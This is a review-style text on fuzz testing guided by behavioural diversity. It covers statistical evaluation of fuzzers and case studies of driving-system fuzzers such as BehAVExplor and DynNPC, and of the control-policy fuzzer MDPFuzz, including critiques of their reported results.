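A real fuzzer is worse than this ideal tester in one respect, because it often repeats behaviour it has seen. But a fuzzer that follows near misses may be better at choosing what to test next, because it uses some evidence about where the errors are, while the ideal tester picks its next class blindly. The proofs don't cover fuzzers that use such evidence, but they do show that avoiding repetition justifies only limited extra effort.

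Böhme and Paul also propose a hybrid that starts with random tests and switches to systematic ones once the expected wait for the next new class exceeds the time a systematic test takes. If the classes are equal in size and a systematic test takes twice as long as a random one, the hybrid switches when random testing has found half the classes. In simulations, it did at least about as well as the better of the two methods. The same plan suits a behaviour-guided fuzzer, because the random tests also provide an estimate of the failure rate and serve as pilot runs for setting thresholds.

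### The dispute over adaptive random testing

The question of computing time first arose with adaptive random testing, which runs the candidate farthest from all earlier tests. Its supporters usually counted the tests needed to reach the first failure, and *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* reports that some studies found a reduction of 50 per cent. Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, objected that this count leaves out the time spent calculating distances, and that earlier studies had relied on simulations or on programs with unrealistically high failure rates. They ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 mutated programs, each with a small fault inserted automatically.

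Their best-known example is a small program that classifies triangles, with a fault that about one input in 66,000 triggers. According to the summary in *Adaptive Random Testing with Q-grams* (Biagiola, Feldt and Tonella, 2024), the two methods needed statistically indistinguishable numbers of tests, but adaptive random testing took 47.7 minutes on average and random testing took 10.3 milliseconds.

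Arcuri and Briand then asked how slow a program would have to be for the method to save time if it halved the number of tests. It would need about 33,000 tests instead of 66,000, saving one execution for each one it made. But before each execution, it would compare ten candidates with about 16,500 earlier tests on average, which takes 165,000 distance calculations. Running the program once would therefore have to take more than 165,000 times as long as calculating one distance, which they considered highly unlikely. They also proved that the method's advantage shrinks as failures become more common. The advantage is therefore largest when failures are rare, but rare failures also take the most tests and distance calculations to find.

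Bertrand Meyer, whose group had published a version of the method for object-oriented programs, replied within months in *Testing insights* (Meyer, 2011). He accepted the main point, that the right measure is the number of faults found as a function of time, and added that his group's paper had openly reported that its method took 1.6 times as long as random testing to find the first fault. But he rejected inserted faults as evidence because, in his experience, they tend to be slips such as a wrong operator and seldom resemble a programmer's errors of logic. He said he knew of no good empirical studies on this. He also said the complaint about simulations and artificial case studies did not apply to his group, which had tested real, delivered software.

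Biagiola and colleagues replied by removing most of the calculations. Their program keeps a running count of short sequences of symbols in all earlier tests. If those tests are "aba", "abb" and "bc", for example, the pair "ab" has occurred twice and "ba", "bb" and "bc" once each. The program then runs the candidate that would give these counts the highest entropy. It makes one calculation per candidate however many tests came before, so the method is worthwhile if a test takes at least about ten times as long as that calculation. On six web applications, where tests took seconds and the calculation milliseconds, it covered on average four times as many unique targets as random testing. The targets were parts of the applications' functionality rather than faults, so the result addresses the objection about computing time better than Meyer's demand for real faults.

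The objection about computing time also has less force when the fuzzer tests a driving system. In a campaign of 1,000 runs, comparing each finished run with all earlier ones takes an average of about 500 distance calculations per run. At a millisecond each, these add half a second to a simulation that may last 20 seconds. For a small control policy that finishes a run in a few milliseconds, the same half-second would take up nearly all the testing time.

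### Estimating what the tests have missed

Neither side of that dispute offered a way to tell how much a campaign had missed. Böhme (2018) borrowed one from ecology in *STADS*. A biologist sampling insects in a rainforest wants to know how many species the sample has missed. In testing, each test corresponds to an insect, and a species can be any class the tester can recognise, such as a path through the code or a kind of crash. The most useful quantity is the discovery probability, the chance that the next test belongs to a species not yet seen.

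*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the Good-Turing method can estimate the probability that the next test reveals a new species, whatever the mix of common and rare species. The simplest estimate is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of tests. For example, if 1,000 random tests at the junction have reached 60 cells of a behaviour map, and 4 of those cells contain a single run, the chance that the next run enters a new cell is about 0.4 per cent. If failures count as separate species and none has appeared, 0.4 per cent is also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next test fails.

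The method assumes that the rare species already found carry information about those still missing. Simple estimates also assume that every test comes from the same distribution, but a guided fuzzer breaks this assumption because it uses the results of earlier tests to choose later ones. Böhme checked the effect by running AFL on six programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates were reasonably accurate despite the guidance and improved as the campaigns grew longer. He calls the study preliminary. AFL also runs far more tests than a driving simulator allows, so the estimates may be much worse after a few hundred simulations. They also cover only the species that the particular fuzzer can generate.

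### Setting up a fair comparison

The only way to find out whether a particular fuzzer beats random testing on a particular system is to run both, and such experiments are often flawed. For *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees and colleagues examined 32 papers on fuzzing and found problems in every paper's evaluation. Three years later, *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) reported that most studies still gave tests of statistical significance for only some of their experiments, or for none.

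A comparison needs two baselines, random testing and an ablated version, which is the same fuzzer without the diversity score. Random testing shows whether the fuzzer as a whole is worth using. The ablated version shows whether the diversity score contributes anything, since a fuzzer that also rewards near misses may beat random testing only because it follows them. The ablated version should not compute the diversity score at all. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that the only such baseline in the original MDPFuzz code still computed the novelty scores and then ignored them, which slowed it down unnecessarily.

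The tester should report results for equal numbers of tests, to show whether guidance picks better tests, and for equal hours, to show whether it picks them quickly enough. Results in hours depend on the hardware, so a reader with a faster simulator may need both. The budget should include any runs the fuzzer uses to fill its first corpus, as in Mazouni and Gotlieb's experiments. The tester should also plot the number of distinct failures over the whole session. In Böhme and Paul's example, random testing is ahead at 800 units of time and level at 1,600, so a single final count would depend on when the experiment stopped.

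Both methods involve chance, so each needs several independent sessions. *SoK* (2024), a review of how researchers evaluate fuzzers, reports that Klees and colleagues used 30. The tester should compare sessions rather than individual failures, because a fuzzer's failures within one session are often derived from each other, so 500 of them are not 500 independent observations. The usual significance test is the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks the sessions of both methods together and checks whether one method's sessions tend to rank higher.

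An effect size shows how large the difference is. The Vargha-Delaney statistic $\hat{A}_{12}$ is the share of all pairs of sessions in which the first method did better, with ties counting as half. For example, if five guided sessions find 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7 kinds of failure and five random ones find 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5, the guided fuzzer's total is 20 of the 25 pairs, so $\hat{A}_{12}$ is 0.80. This is a large effect, but with so few sessions it is not significant (p is about 0.1). With three sessions per method, the lowest possible exact two-sided p is 0.10, even if every session of one method beats every session of the other. Mazouni and Gotlieb ran only three per method in the driving simulator CARLA, so this test could not have confirmed any difference there at the 5 per cent level.

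### Counting distinct failures across methods

Counting distinct failures means grouping them, and the grouping must be the same for all methods. If the tester clusters each method's failures separately, one method may get 12 clusters and another 5 only because the algorithm divided the first method's failures more finely. Sorokin and colleagues avoid this by pooling the failures of all methods, clustering them once and checking which clusters each method reached.

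A method that finds more failures will usually reach more clusters, even if its failures are no more varied. A type of failure that makes up 1 per cent of a method's failures has a 98 per cent chance of appearing among 400 of them, but only a 63 per cent chance among 100. Sorokin and colleagues therefore compare samples of equal size. They take the smallest number of failures found by any method, draw that many at random from each other method's failures, repeat the draw 20 times and average the results.

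Equal-sized samples show how varied the failures are, but not how many kinds were found in the whole session. A method that found 400 failures may have found every kind the other method did, plus three more, and still look less varied in samples of 100. The total number of kinds matters more to a developer who wants to repair as much as possible, so the tester should report both measures.

When people sort the failures by hand, they should not know which method found each one. Someone who expects the guided fuzzer to do well may unintentionally split its crashes into finer groups. A colleague can mix the recordings and remove the labels, and two people can then sort them independently and report how often they agree. Such judgements vary even among people who know the product. When ten participants from BMW rated an in-car assistant's answers for Sorokin and colleagues, their agreement on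 how direct the answers were had a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.43, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

### Scoring a method by its own descriptor

Suppose a fuzzer at the junction uses the colour of the van as its descriptor. It finds ten crashes with vans of ten colours, and in all of them the car pulled out too early. Random testing finds three crashes, all with white vans. The car pulled out too early in one, braked late in another, and drifted across a lane line in the third. The fuzzer scores higher on colour, by ten to one, even though it found only one kind of driving error and random testing found three.

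The comparison by colour is circular because the fuzzer kept tests for having new colours. A count of colours therefore only confirms that the search met its objective. That is worth checking, since a search can fail to do so, but it is not evidence of more distinct failures. Real studies use more sensible descriptors than the colour of a van, but they have a milder form of the same problem, as with DeepHyperion's map.

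Two descriptors can also overlap without being identical. Sorokin and colleagues' search rewards distance between embeddings of the test inputs. They measure the diversity of the failures by embedding each input together with the system's answer, using the same embedding model that helps the search remove duplicates. An unusual input can therefore raise both the search's reward and the final diversity score. This may favour the guided versions, though random testing still matched the best of them in average coverage.

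The tester can avoid most of this by choosing the final grouping before the campaign and basing it on information the search did not use. If the search used speed and standstill time, the grouping might use the first moment of impact or a blind human judgement of the cause. If developers can repair the faults, counting repairs is better still. If no independent grouping is available, the tester can at least repeat the comparison with several descriptors and check whether the same method does best each time.

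### Failures that do not recur

A failure is flaky if the same test sometimes fails and sometimes passes. CARLA randomly picks which way other vehicles turn at an intersection, and Mazouni and Gotlieb know of no way to control this completely. They fixed the random settings in two of the other environments they tested, so that the same input always led to the same run. This makes failures reproducible, but a failure may then depend on that one setting, so the test is worth rerunning under a few others.

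Flaky failures distort a comparison because each may look like a separate kind of failure. Suppose a timing fault in the simulator makes one run in 50 fail. A session of 1,000 tests then contains about 20 spurious failures, and if each looks different from every other failure, they may outnumber the real kinds.

The remedy is to rerun every failing test from every method, including random testing, and apply a rule fixed in advance. A rule that requires at least two failures in ten reruns removes about 98 per cent of those spurious failures. It keeps 99 per cent of the failures that occur half the time, but only 62 per cent of those that occur one time in five. A car that crashes in one in five attempts at the same junction still has a serious fault, so the tester should list the rejected failures separately, with the number of times each recurred.

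## Testing driving systems

BehAVExplor (Cheng et al., 2023) is a fuzzer that combines a descriptor, a diversity score, a rule for keeping tests and a way of choosing seeds. It tests Apollo 6.0 in the LGSVL simulator. Each test is a set of other vehicles, each with a route and waypoints that set its position and speed. The fuzzer changes only this traffic, while the tested car's task, such as turning left at a junction, stays the same throughout a session.

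### Turning a drive into a sequence of labels

The simulator records the car's speed, heading and acceleration in frames that may be unevenly spaced in time, so BehAVExplor interpolates between them to get one state every tenth of a second. A single state doesn't show whether the car is overtaking or turning a corner, so the program slides a window of ten states, or one second, along the recording. For each quantity in the window, it computes eight statistics: the mean, minimum, maximum, variance, average change between states, average size of that change, and measures of non-linearity and complexity.

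K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then sorts the windows from all the seeds into ten groups, which the researchers call abstract states. Each window gets the number of its group, so a 20-second drive becomes a sequence of about 200 numbers. One group might hold steady driving and another hard braking, though nobody has to name them. When a new behaviour enters the corpus, the program clusters the windows again. Group 3 may then contain different behaviour, so the stored sequences would need relabelling, but the published pseudocode includes no step for this.

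The distance between two sequences $a$ and $b$ is

$$dis(a,b) = \frac{Hamming(a,b) + |len(a)-len(b)|}{\max(len(a),len(b))}$$

where the Hamming distance counts the positions with different labels, over the stretch that both sequences cover. Take the sequences 11233 and 1223344. Their first five labels differ only in the second position, so the Hamming distance is 1. One sequence is two labels longer than the other, and the longer one has seven labels. The distance is therefore (1 + 2)/7, or 0.43. This is above BehAVExplor's threshold of 0.4, so the second drive counts as new if no other stored drive is closer.

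Cheng and colleagues rejected dynamic time warping, a common way to compare recordings, because it stretches one sequence to fit the other. It would give the drives 123 and 112233 a distance of 0, although the second took twice as long. Their formula gives 5/6. They wanted such drives to count as different because the car in the slower one may have been stuck behind another vehicle.

The disadvantage is that the formula also reacts to small delays. The sequences 1122334 and 1112233 describe nearly the same manoeuvres, with those in the second starting one step later, yet they are also 0.43 apart. The effect is milder with ten labels a second. A one-second delay makes the labels differ for about a second after each change of behaviour, so a 30-second drive would need about 12 changes to reach the threshold.

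### How the fuzzer spends its effort

BehAVExplor puts failing tests on a list and never mutates them. It keeps a passing test if its behaviour is new or if it came closer to a violation than its seed did. It measures closeness by a violation degree, which is the sum of the smallest gap to another vehicle, the smallest distance to a line the car must not cross, and a term that falls as the car stops farther from its destination. A lower value means the run came closer to breaking a rule. The fuzzer stores the behaviour of passing tests only, so it can't detect when a crash repeats an earlier one. It encourages varied failures indirectly, by starting from varied passing runs.

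Each starting seed has an energy of 1, and seeds with more energy have a higher chance of selection. After the fuzzer has mutated a seed and run the mutant, it changes the seed's energy by

$$\Delta E = 0.5\,\Delta_F + 0.5\,\Delta_V - 0.05$$

If the mutant failed, $\Delta_F$ is the share of the seed's mutants that have failed so far. If it passed, $\Delta_F$ is minus one tenth of the share that have passed. The fixed deduction of 0.05 stops the fuzzer from choosing the same seed for ever. The remaining term is

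$$\Delta_V = \frac{O_s - O_{s'}}{1 - dis(s',s) + \gamma}$$

where $O_s$ and $O_{s'}$ are the violation degrees of the seed and the mutant, and $\gamma$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose one of a seed's four mutants has failed. The latest one passed, came one metre closer to a violation than the seed and lies at a distance of 0.5 from it. Then $\Delta_F$ is -0.075 and $\Delta_V$ is 2, so the seed's energy rises by about 0.91. The change in violation degree dominates the result.

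Energy also determines the kind of mutation. If a seed's energy is above 0.5, the fuzzer keeps the vehicles' routes and alters only their waypoints, which is a small change. Otherwise, it gives some vehicles new routes, because small changes to the seed have not led to violations. In both cases, each vehicle has an even chance of being changed.

The formulas have a side effect that the paper doesn't discuss. A newly kept test starts with an energy of $1 + 0.5\,\Delta_V$, and a test with new behaviour lies more than 0.4 from its seed. If such a test is also at least 1.2 metres farther from a violation than its seed, its starting energy is zero or less, so the fuzzer will never select it. The researchers introduced energy to stop tests with new but harmless behaviour from taking up too much of the search. Taken literally, the formulas would exclude many of these tests completely, although the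 program may scale the distances differently.

### What the campaign found

The researchers used four driving tasks: going straight across a junction without traffic lights, turning left there, following a lane and changing lanes. They compared BehAVExplor with random mutation of seeds and with two guided tools. AVFuzzer uses a genetic algorithm to find dangerous scenarios and then searches near them, while SAMOTA trains models to predict which scenarios will fail. They ran each method for five 12-hour sessions per task. The table gives the average number of distinct kinds of violation per session, and also includes results for a version of BehAVExplor without behaviour guidance.

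| Task | Random | AVFuzzer | SAMOTA | BehAVExplor | Without behaviour guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 6.2 | 6.8 | 4.2 | 9.4 | 6.0 |
| Left turn | 4.8 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 4.6 |
| Follow a lane | 4.4 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Change lanes | 4.8 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 3.4 |

BehAVExplor outperformed random testing by a wide margin at the junction but only slightly on the straight road. When the car had to change lanes, the five BehAVExplor sessions found 28 failures in total (counting each kind once per session) and the five random sessions found 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

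Across all 20 sessions, BehAVExplor found 16 kinds of violation and random testing found 10. BehAVExplor alone found a collision in which Apollo, turning left, stopped for an approaching vehicle and then set off again into its path. Random testing also missed a deadlock in which Apollo and another vehicle blocked each other. But it found several basic faults, including Apollo's tendency to treat a slow vehicle as stationary.

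BehAVExplor's guidance took little time away from the simulations. It spent 1.18 of its 12 hours on work other than running scenarios, compared with 0.70 hours for random testing. SAMOTA spent 5.74 hours on such work, mostly because it had to train and run its predictive models.

### What the behaviour guidance contributed

The version without behaviour guidance still rewarded closeness to a violation and still used energy. It found more violations than the full program in every task, averaging about 70 per session, compared with about 32 for random testing. But it found fewer kinds of violation than random testing in all four tasks. Following near misses produced more violations but made them less varied, and behaviour guidance reversed the loss of variety. This comparison is the paper's strongest evidence for recording behaviour.

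Energy contributed less to variety than the behaviour guidance did. Without energy, BehAVExplor found 8.8, 7.2, 5.4 and 5.6 kinds in the four tasks, an average of 0.4 fewer, compared with about 2.7 fewer without the behaviour guidance. In the lane-changing task, the version without energy also ran over 30 more scenarios in the same time, which may have partly offset its disadvantage.

Cheng and colleagues also correlated behaviour distance with "violation fitness". They found correlations between -0.22 and -0.28, with p below 0.001 in every task, and concluded that diversity conflicts with finding violations. However, elsewhere in the paper "fitness" means the violation degree, for which lower is more dangerous. If it means the same here, unusual runs came slightly closer to violations. Either way the relationship is weak, since a correlation of -0.28 accounts for only about 8 per cent of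 the variation, and the ablation is clearer evidence of a conflict.

The one-second window also appears to help. In the task of driving straight across the junction, BehAVExplor found 5 kinds of violation with a window of 1 state, 7 with 5 states, 10 with 10 states and 8 with 15 states. The researchers compared window lengths on only one of the four tasks, so the best length for the others is unknown.

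### Weaknesses in the evidence

The researchers sorted the violations by hand according to what the car did and why the violation happened. They don't say whether the people who sorted them knew which method had produced each recording. These groups are at least separate from the ten clusters that guided the search, so BehAVExplor was not scored directly by its own descriptor.

About 64 per cent of the violations BehAVExplor found were failures to reach the destination, and only about 14 per cent were collisions. Waiting too long behind a slow vehicle counts as a violation, just as a crash does. Such a delay is a legitimate fault in a driving system, but readers who take "safety violations" to mean crashes will overestimate how many crashes there were.

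LGSVL was slow to produce laser-scanner data, and the delay could have caused false failures. The researchers therefore bypassed Apollo's perception module and gave the rest of the system the true positions of the other vehicles. As a result, the campaign did not test Apollo's perception networks, and its results mainly concern prediction, planning and control.

Some of the printed numbers can't be right. In the lane-changing task, BehAVExplor's three types of violation average 6.2, 6.6 and 38.8 per session, which add up to 51.6, but the table gives 61.6. The paper's main claim, 61.8 per cent more violations than AVFuzzer, is based on the wrong total, and the correct figure is 55.4 per cent. The introduction claims an average of 7.2 more kinds than the best baseline, but 7.2 is BehAVExplor's own average, and its lead over AVFuzzer is 1.8.

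A more important error here is in the random testing results. The paper lists only two kinds of destination failure that random testing found over all its sessions, but reports an average of more than two such kinds per session in three of the four tasks (2.4, 2.2 and 2.2). If those averages are correct, at least one session must have found a third kind, so random testing's total should be at least 11 instead of 10. BehAVExplor would still lead. The paper reports no significance test for the number of violations or kinds, so the small differences on the straight road deserve little confidence.

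### BehAVExplor in another laboratory

In *DynNPC*, Lu, Tian and colleagues (2024) reran BehAVExplor as a baseline for their own tool. They tested Apollo 8.0, with its perception module on, on a four-lane straight road and at a crossroads with traffic lights. Each tool had five 12-hour sessions on each road, except that AV-Fuzzer wasn't run at the crossroads because its public version can't handle them.

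In BehAVExplor, the other vehicles follow plans made before the simulation starts and don't react to the tested car. One of them may hit the tested car from behind while that car is standing still, which reveals little about Apollo. Lu and colleagues used a diagnosis tool based on a language model to remove violations that weren't the tested car's fault. They then grouped the rest by type of violation, the manoeuvres of the other vehicles, and the cause or faulty module. They used a causal analysis tool for the collisions, and people examined the other violations.

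| Tool | Straight road: violations | Car at fault | Kinds | Crossroads: violations | Car at fault | Kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 245.8 | 36.6 | 4.8 | – | – | – |
| AutoFuzz | 160.6 | 27.6 | 3.0 | 112.4 | 15.2 | 2.6 |
| CRISCO | 138.4 | 67.4 | 6.6 | 104.0 | 33.4 | 3.2 |
| BehAVExplor | 101.8 | 75.8 | 10.2 | 84.8 | 47.4 | 4.4 |
| DynNPC, random starting set-ups | 112.0 | 88.7 | 5.8 | 66.4 | 53.9 | 2.6 |
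| DynNPC | 190.2 | 153.4 | 11.8 | 85.0 | 69.8 | 7.2 |

Of the four older tools, BehAVExplor reported the fewest violations on both roads but found the most kinds of violation for which the car was to blame. This supports the original result, and Lu and colleagues had no obvious reason to favour BehAVExplor over the other baselines. With perception on, BehAVExplor also found a fault that the first campaign could not have found. Apollo detected two crashed vehicles ahead as one large obstacle in the next lane and drove into the vehicle blocking its own lane.

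The re-run also shows a weakness in the 2023 counts, which included violations regardless of who caused them. This time, the car was not at fault in 26 per cent of BehAVExplor's violations on the straight road and 44 per cent at the crossroads. A fuzzer that rewards unusual behaviour will also reward unusual behaviour caused by another vehicle driving into the car.

The experiment has no plain random baseline. The closest is the version of DynNPC with random starting set-ups, which found fewer kinds than BehAVExplor on both roads. But DynNPC's vehicles react to the tested car during the run, so the two tools differ in more than guidance. The paper's figures for how AV-Fuzzer and BehAVExplor divided their 12 hours match the 2023 paper's to the hundredth of an hour, even though the Apollo version and roads were different. These figures may have come from the earlier paper instead of new measurements.

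DynNPC uses a genetic algorithm to pick the starting set-up, but does not record behaviour to guide its search. The other vehicles then yield, overtake or obstruct according to what the tested car is doing. Rules limit their movements, including how close to the car they may be when they brake or change lanes in front of it. With a minimum distance of 20 metres, there were about 405 violations per session, of 7.0 kinds, and the car was at fault in 35 per cent of them. At 30 metres, there were about 138 violations, of 9.5 kinds, and the car was at fault in 81 per cent. At 40 metres, the car was at fault in 95 per cent, but the number of kinds fell to 5.5, since traffic that drives too carefully seldom puts the system in difficulty.

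### Later fuzzers

BehAVExplor's descriptor covers only the tested car. If the car makes the same lane change into an empty lane and into an occupied one, the two runs may look alike, although only the second is dangerous. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, which shares two authors with the BehAVExplor paper, introduces Causal-Fuzzer, a tool meant to correct this. The tool divides the area around the car into 32 zones and records which zones hold other vehicles, what the car does and whether a violation follows. For each run, it estimates a graph of which zones influence which actions, and which zones and actions lead to a violation. A test counts as new if its graph contains a new combination of these links.

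The fuzzer also uses the graph to guide mutation. About half the time it mutates the scenario at random, and otherwise it changes the vehicles with more influence on the tested car more often. In one example, a vehicle in the oncoming lane has an estimated influence of 0.04, while a vehicle in the next lane has 0.73.

The researchers ran Causal-Fuzzer on four tasks in Apollo 7.0, with only two 10-hour sessions per task. It found an average of 98.4 violations of 12.9 kinds. Random testing found 7.5 violations of 5.6 kinds. DoppelTest, which controls several cars with the same driving system, found 42.4 violations, more than five times as many as random testing, but only 5.5 kinds. However, a "kind" is a distinct combination of links in the causal graph, and Causal-Fuzzer searches for these combinations, so the measure favours it. The study didn't compare Causal-Fuzzer with BehAVExplor, so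 it doesn't show whether causal graphs work better than clusters of behaviour.

Building the graph takes time too. Causal-Fuzzer spent about 4.3 seconds on feedback after each test, compared with 0.04 seconds for random testing. In the lane-changing task, it ran an average of 69 scenarios before finding its first violation, while random testing needed 31. But on average over all four tasks, it found the first violation much sooner than any baseline.

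Automated parking allows a simpler descriptor. *APSFuzz* (Bu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) adapts BehAVExplor to test the parking functions of Autoware. The car starts and finishes in the same places throughout a campaign, so APSFuzz compares its paths directly, using the dynamic time warping that BehAVExplor's designers had rejected. It also changes the energy rule to take into account whether a failure is new, which BehAVExplor's rule does not. Each seed starts with a score of 5 and loses a point whenever its mutant reveals no new misbehaviour. The seed's energy is this score multiplied by its average distance from the other seeds, so after five unsuccessful attempts the energy reaches zero and the fuzzer drops the seed.

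APSFuzz found 74 distinct failing scenarios across six parking maps. With seeds chosen at random, it found 40 in the same number of tests, which suggests that guiding the choice of seeds helped. APSFuzz also uses the car's last path to make other vehicles and pedestrians cross it, and removing this step had a larger effect, reducing the total from 74 to 11. The advantage of guided over random seed choice varied by map, from 17 failing scenarios against 5 on one to 11 against 10 on another.

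The total of 74 scenarios is summed across maps, so the same kind of scenario can count several times. The researchers traced all 74 to five root causes. In one, a vehicle moving forward at two centimetres a second made Autoware replan its path repeatedly until it ran out of time. Autoware's developers repaired that fault and confirmed two others. As in BehAVExplor's campaign, the fuzzer supplied the true positions of surrounding objects, so it did not test perception.

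Evaluations of other recent tools report totals or rates of violations, which do not show how varied the violations are. *MARL-OT* (2025) reports a violation rate of 10.1 per cent on a straight road with several vehicles trained together by reinforcement learning, compared with 0.3 per cent for a genetic algorithm and 0.1 per cent for random testing. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) presents EVITA, which found significantly more speeding and traffic-light violations in Apollo than DoppelTest did.

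In *FuzzSense*, Roberts, Teply and colleagues (2025) propose a framework for running several driving fuzzers together, since existing tools target different parts of the system, such as the sensors or the traffic. Adoption in industry may depend on more basic simulation capabilities. For *From Research to Practice* (2026), practitioners assessed AutoFuzz, which seeks diverse traffic violations. They found it promising, but their simulation systems could not yet run it at scale. Many of their scenarios also come from recorded drives, in which they can't freely change the traffic.

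### Driving-test competitions

*SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in which six tools competed to generate roads that made a simulated car leave its lane. There was no other traffic, and the weather never changed. The contest used two driving agents. One knew the shape of the whole road in advance, and the other, DAVE-2, was a neural network that steered from camera images. Each tool had three hours per session, with six sessions on the first agent and five on DAVE-2.

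The organisers chose four axes for mapping the failures and divided each into ten intervals. Two axes described the road (its sharpest bend and the range of directions it covered) and two described the drive (variation in steering and average position in the lane). They calculated these features only for the 30 metres before and after each failure. A tool's score was the share of cells it reached, out of all the cells that any tool had reached on that agent.

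CRAG, which builds roads from planned combinations of lengths and curvatures, found the most failures on both agents, averaging 43.3 per session on the first and 6.0 on DAVE-2. RIGAA, which combines reinforcement learning with evolutionary search, came second on both. RoadSign, which promotes diversity in its starting roads, finished fifth with only 1.8 and 2.4 failures, which suggests that varied starting roads don't help much if few of them cause failures.

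Tools that found more failures generally covered more of the map, so counting failures would have produced a similar ranking. In the Apollo tests, by contrast, tools that found many violations often found few kinds. The difference may arise because traffic tests can become repetitive when they fix limits on the number of vehicles and search for near misses, whereas these tools varied the shape of the road directly. It may also come from how coverage is measured, because two failures in separate cells of the map can have the same cause.

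Even CRAG reached only about 8 to 14 per cent of the discovered cells in an average session, so one session of one tool typically misses most of them. The columns for the two agents appear to have been swapped in the published scores. WOGAN, for example, has ten times as much coverage on the agent where it found 0.4 failures as on the one where it found 22.8. This does not affect the final ranking, which adds the two columns together.

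The six tools in the competition did not include BehAVExplor, so the competition can't confirm BehAVExplor's results. Judging by the organisers' descriptions, none of the six was a random generator either, so the scores don't show how much any tool gained over random testing. Including a simple random road generator with the same three hours would have made the scores much more informative.

*Diversity-guided Search Exploration for Self-driving Cars Test Generation through Frenet Space Encoding* (Blattner, Birchler and colleagues, 2024) presents Frenilla, which uses a neural network to predict where a car will leave its lane. A genetic algorithm picks the 3,000 roads with the highest predicted risk, then the 2,000 of those that differ most from the others in shape. Frenilla produced about 509 failures in two hours of simulation, against 20 to 25 for Frenetic in the 2021 competition. The researchers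 did not run Frenetic themselves, which would have made the comparison more reliable, and they used a newer simulator. They also filled the two hours with tests drawn from a set they had already generated and run.

Frenilla's measure of diversity also missed much repetition. The researchers treat two roads as duplicates if they are less than 0.2 apart, and only about 300 of the 1,174 roads they tested were farther than that from every road used to train the network. They describe the median distance of 0.6 as relatively high diversity, but a road can be far from most of the training roads and still be almost identical to one of them.

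## Testing trained control policies

A Markov decision process describes a task as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action, and a rule by which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a function that picks an action in each state. It is often a neural network trained to collect as much reward as possible.

To test a policy, the tester usually chooses a starting state, such as the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and lets the policy act until the run ends. The total reward can serve as a failure score, because a policy that does badly collects little of it. Many of the simulators are fast, so researchers can run thousands of tests per session. For both reasons, policies are well suited to checking whether seeking new behaviour finds more failures.

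### How MDPFuzz works

*MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) is a fuzzer that needs no access to the internals of the policy or the simulator. It mutates only the starting state, because a change halfway through a run could produce a sequence that would never occur in reality. Its oracle looks for crashes and ignores odd decisions, which usually don't lead to crashes. In 1,000 runs of a driving policy in the simulator CARLA, the researchers forced the steering fully left or right in some of each run's 100 frames. Doing this in one frame never caused a collision, and doing it in half of the frames caused one in only 11.5 per cent of runs.

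MDPFuzz first fills its corpus with random starting states. For each one, it also runs the policy from a slightly altered copy and computes a sensitivity,

$$E = \frac{|r - r_\Delta|}{\lVert \Delta S \rVert_2}$$

where $r$ and $r_\Delta$ are the total rewards of the two runs and $\Delta S$ is the change to the starting state. Suppose that moving an aircraft by 0.1 units lowers the reward from 30 to 28. The sensitivity is then 20. If the same move lowers the reward only to 29.8 for another seed, that seed's sensitivity is 2. The fuzzer picks seeds in proportion to their sensitivity, so it picks the first ten times as often. Its mutants are more likely to lead to different behaviour.

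The fuzzer judges novelty by probability density. For a run with states $s_0, \dots, s_{M-1}$, it computes

$$p = p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{M-2}\frac{p(s_t,s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)}$$

Each fraction is the density of the next state given the present one. The formula is valid because of the Markov property, which means that once the present state is known, earlier states add no information about the next one. The fuzzer therefore needs only two models, one for single states and one for pairs of successive states. Both are Gaussian mixtures, which are weighted sums of bell-shaped curves, and the fuzzer updates them as it finds new sequences.

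If a starting state leads to a crash, the fuzzer adds it to the list of failures. If it doesn't, the fuzzer adds it to the corpus when its run earned less reward than its seed's run or when the run's sequence of states has a density below 0.01. In an example from the paper, a new sequence has a density of 0.008, so the fuzzer keeps it and updates the models. Similar sequences then have a density of about 0.048 and no longer count as new.

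Pang and colleagues chose density over distance to save time. In CARLA, comparing a new run with 1,000 stored ones took about 54 seconds, whereas computing the density took 0.25 seconds however many runs came before.

However, the formula has a numerical problem. Densities, unlike probabilities, can be greater than 1, and so can each fraction. A run of 100 states multiplies 99 of these fractions together. The product is about 12,500 if every fraction is 1.1, and about 0.00003 if every fraction is 0.9. Small errors in the models can therefore determine whether a run looks very familiar or completely new. Mazouni and Gotlieb later observed that most of the values were close to either zero or infinity.

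### The original claim

Pang and colleagues used MDPFuzz to test five policies. Two drove cars in CARLA, one steered aircraft in a neural-network version of the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, one controlled three agents that had to reach landmarks without colliding (Coop Navi), and one walked a two-legged robot over obstacles (Bipedal Walker). In three 12-hour sessions per policy, MDPFuzz found an average of 81 to 162 crashes, depending on the policy.

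The researchers also ran the fuzzer without density guidance and report that this version found far fewer crashes. On ACAS Xu, the two versions found about the same number of crashes in the first four hours. The version without density guidance then found almost nothing more, while the full version found another 37 crashes in the remaining eight hours. The full version also covered a larger region of state sequences, but this comparison is circular because the researchers measured the region with the fuzzer's own density models.

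The study has no random baseline for the number of crashes, so it is unclear how much the guidance contributed. The closest comparison is the initial sampling, in which two hours of random starting states produced one crash for the CARLA policy trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers also used the crashes to improve the ACAS Xu policy, by labelling frames from them with the correct actions and training the policy further on those frames. A new 12-hour session then found 29 crashes, down from 139, and the average reward from 3,000 ordinary starting states hardly changed.

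### The replication

Mazouni and Gotlieb first ran the original code and found several bugs. In Coop Navi, the corpus stored references to the starting states instead of copies. The states changed during each run, so the corpus filled with final states, and runs from mutants of these probably ended almost at once. The program also created the altered starting state needed to measure sensitivity but didn't use it. In Bipedal Walker, the check that a mutation changed anything was disabled, so about 20 per cent of mutants were identical to their seeds.

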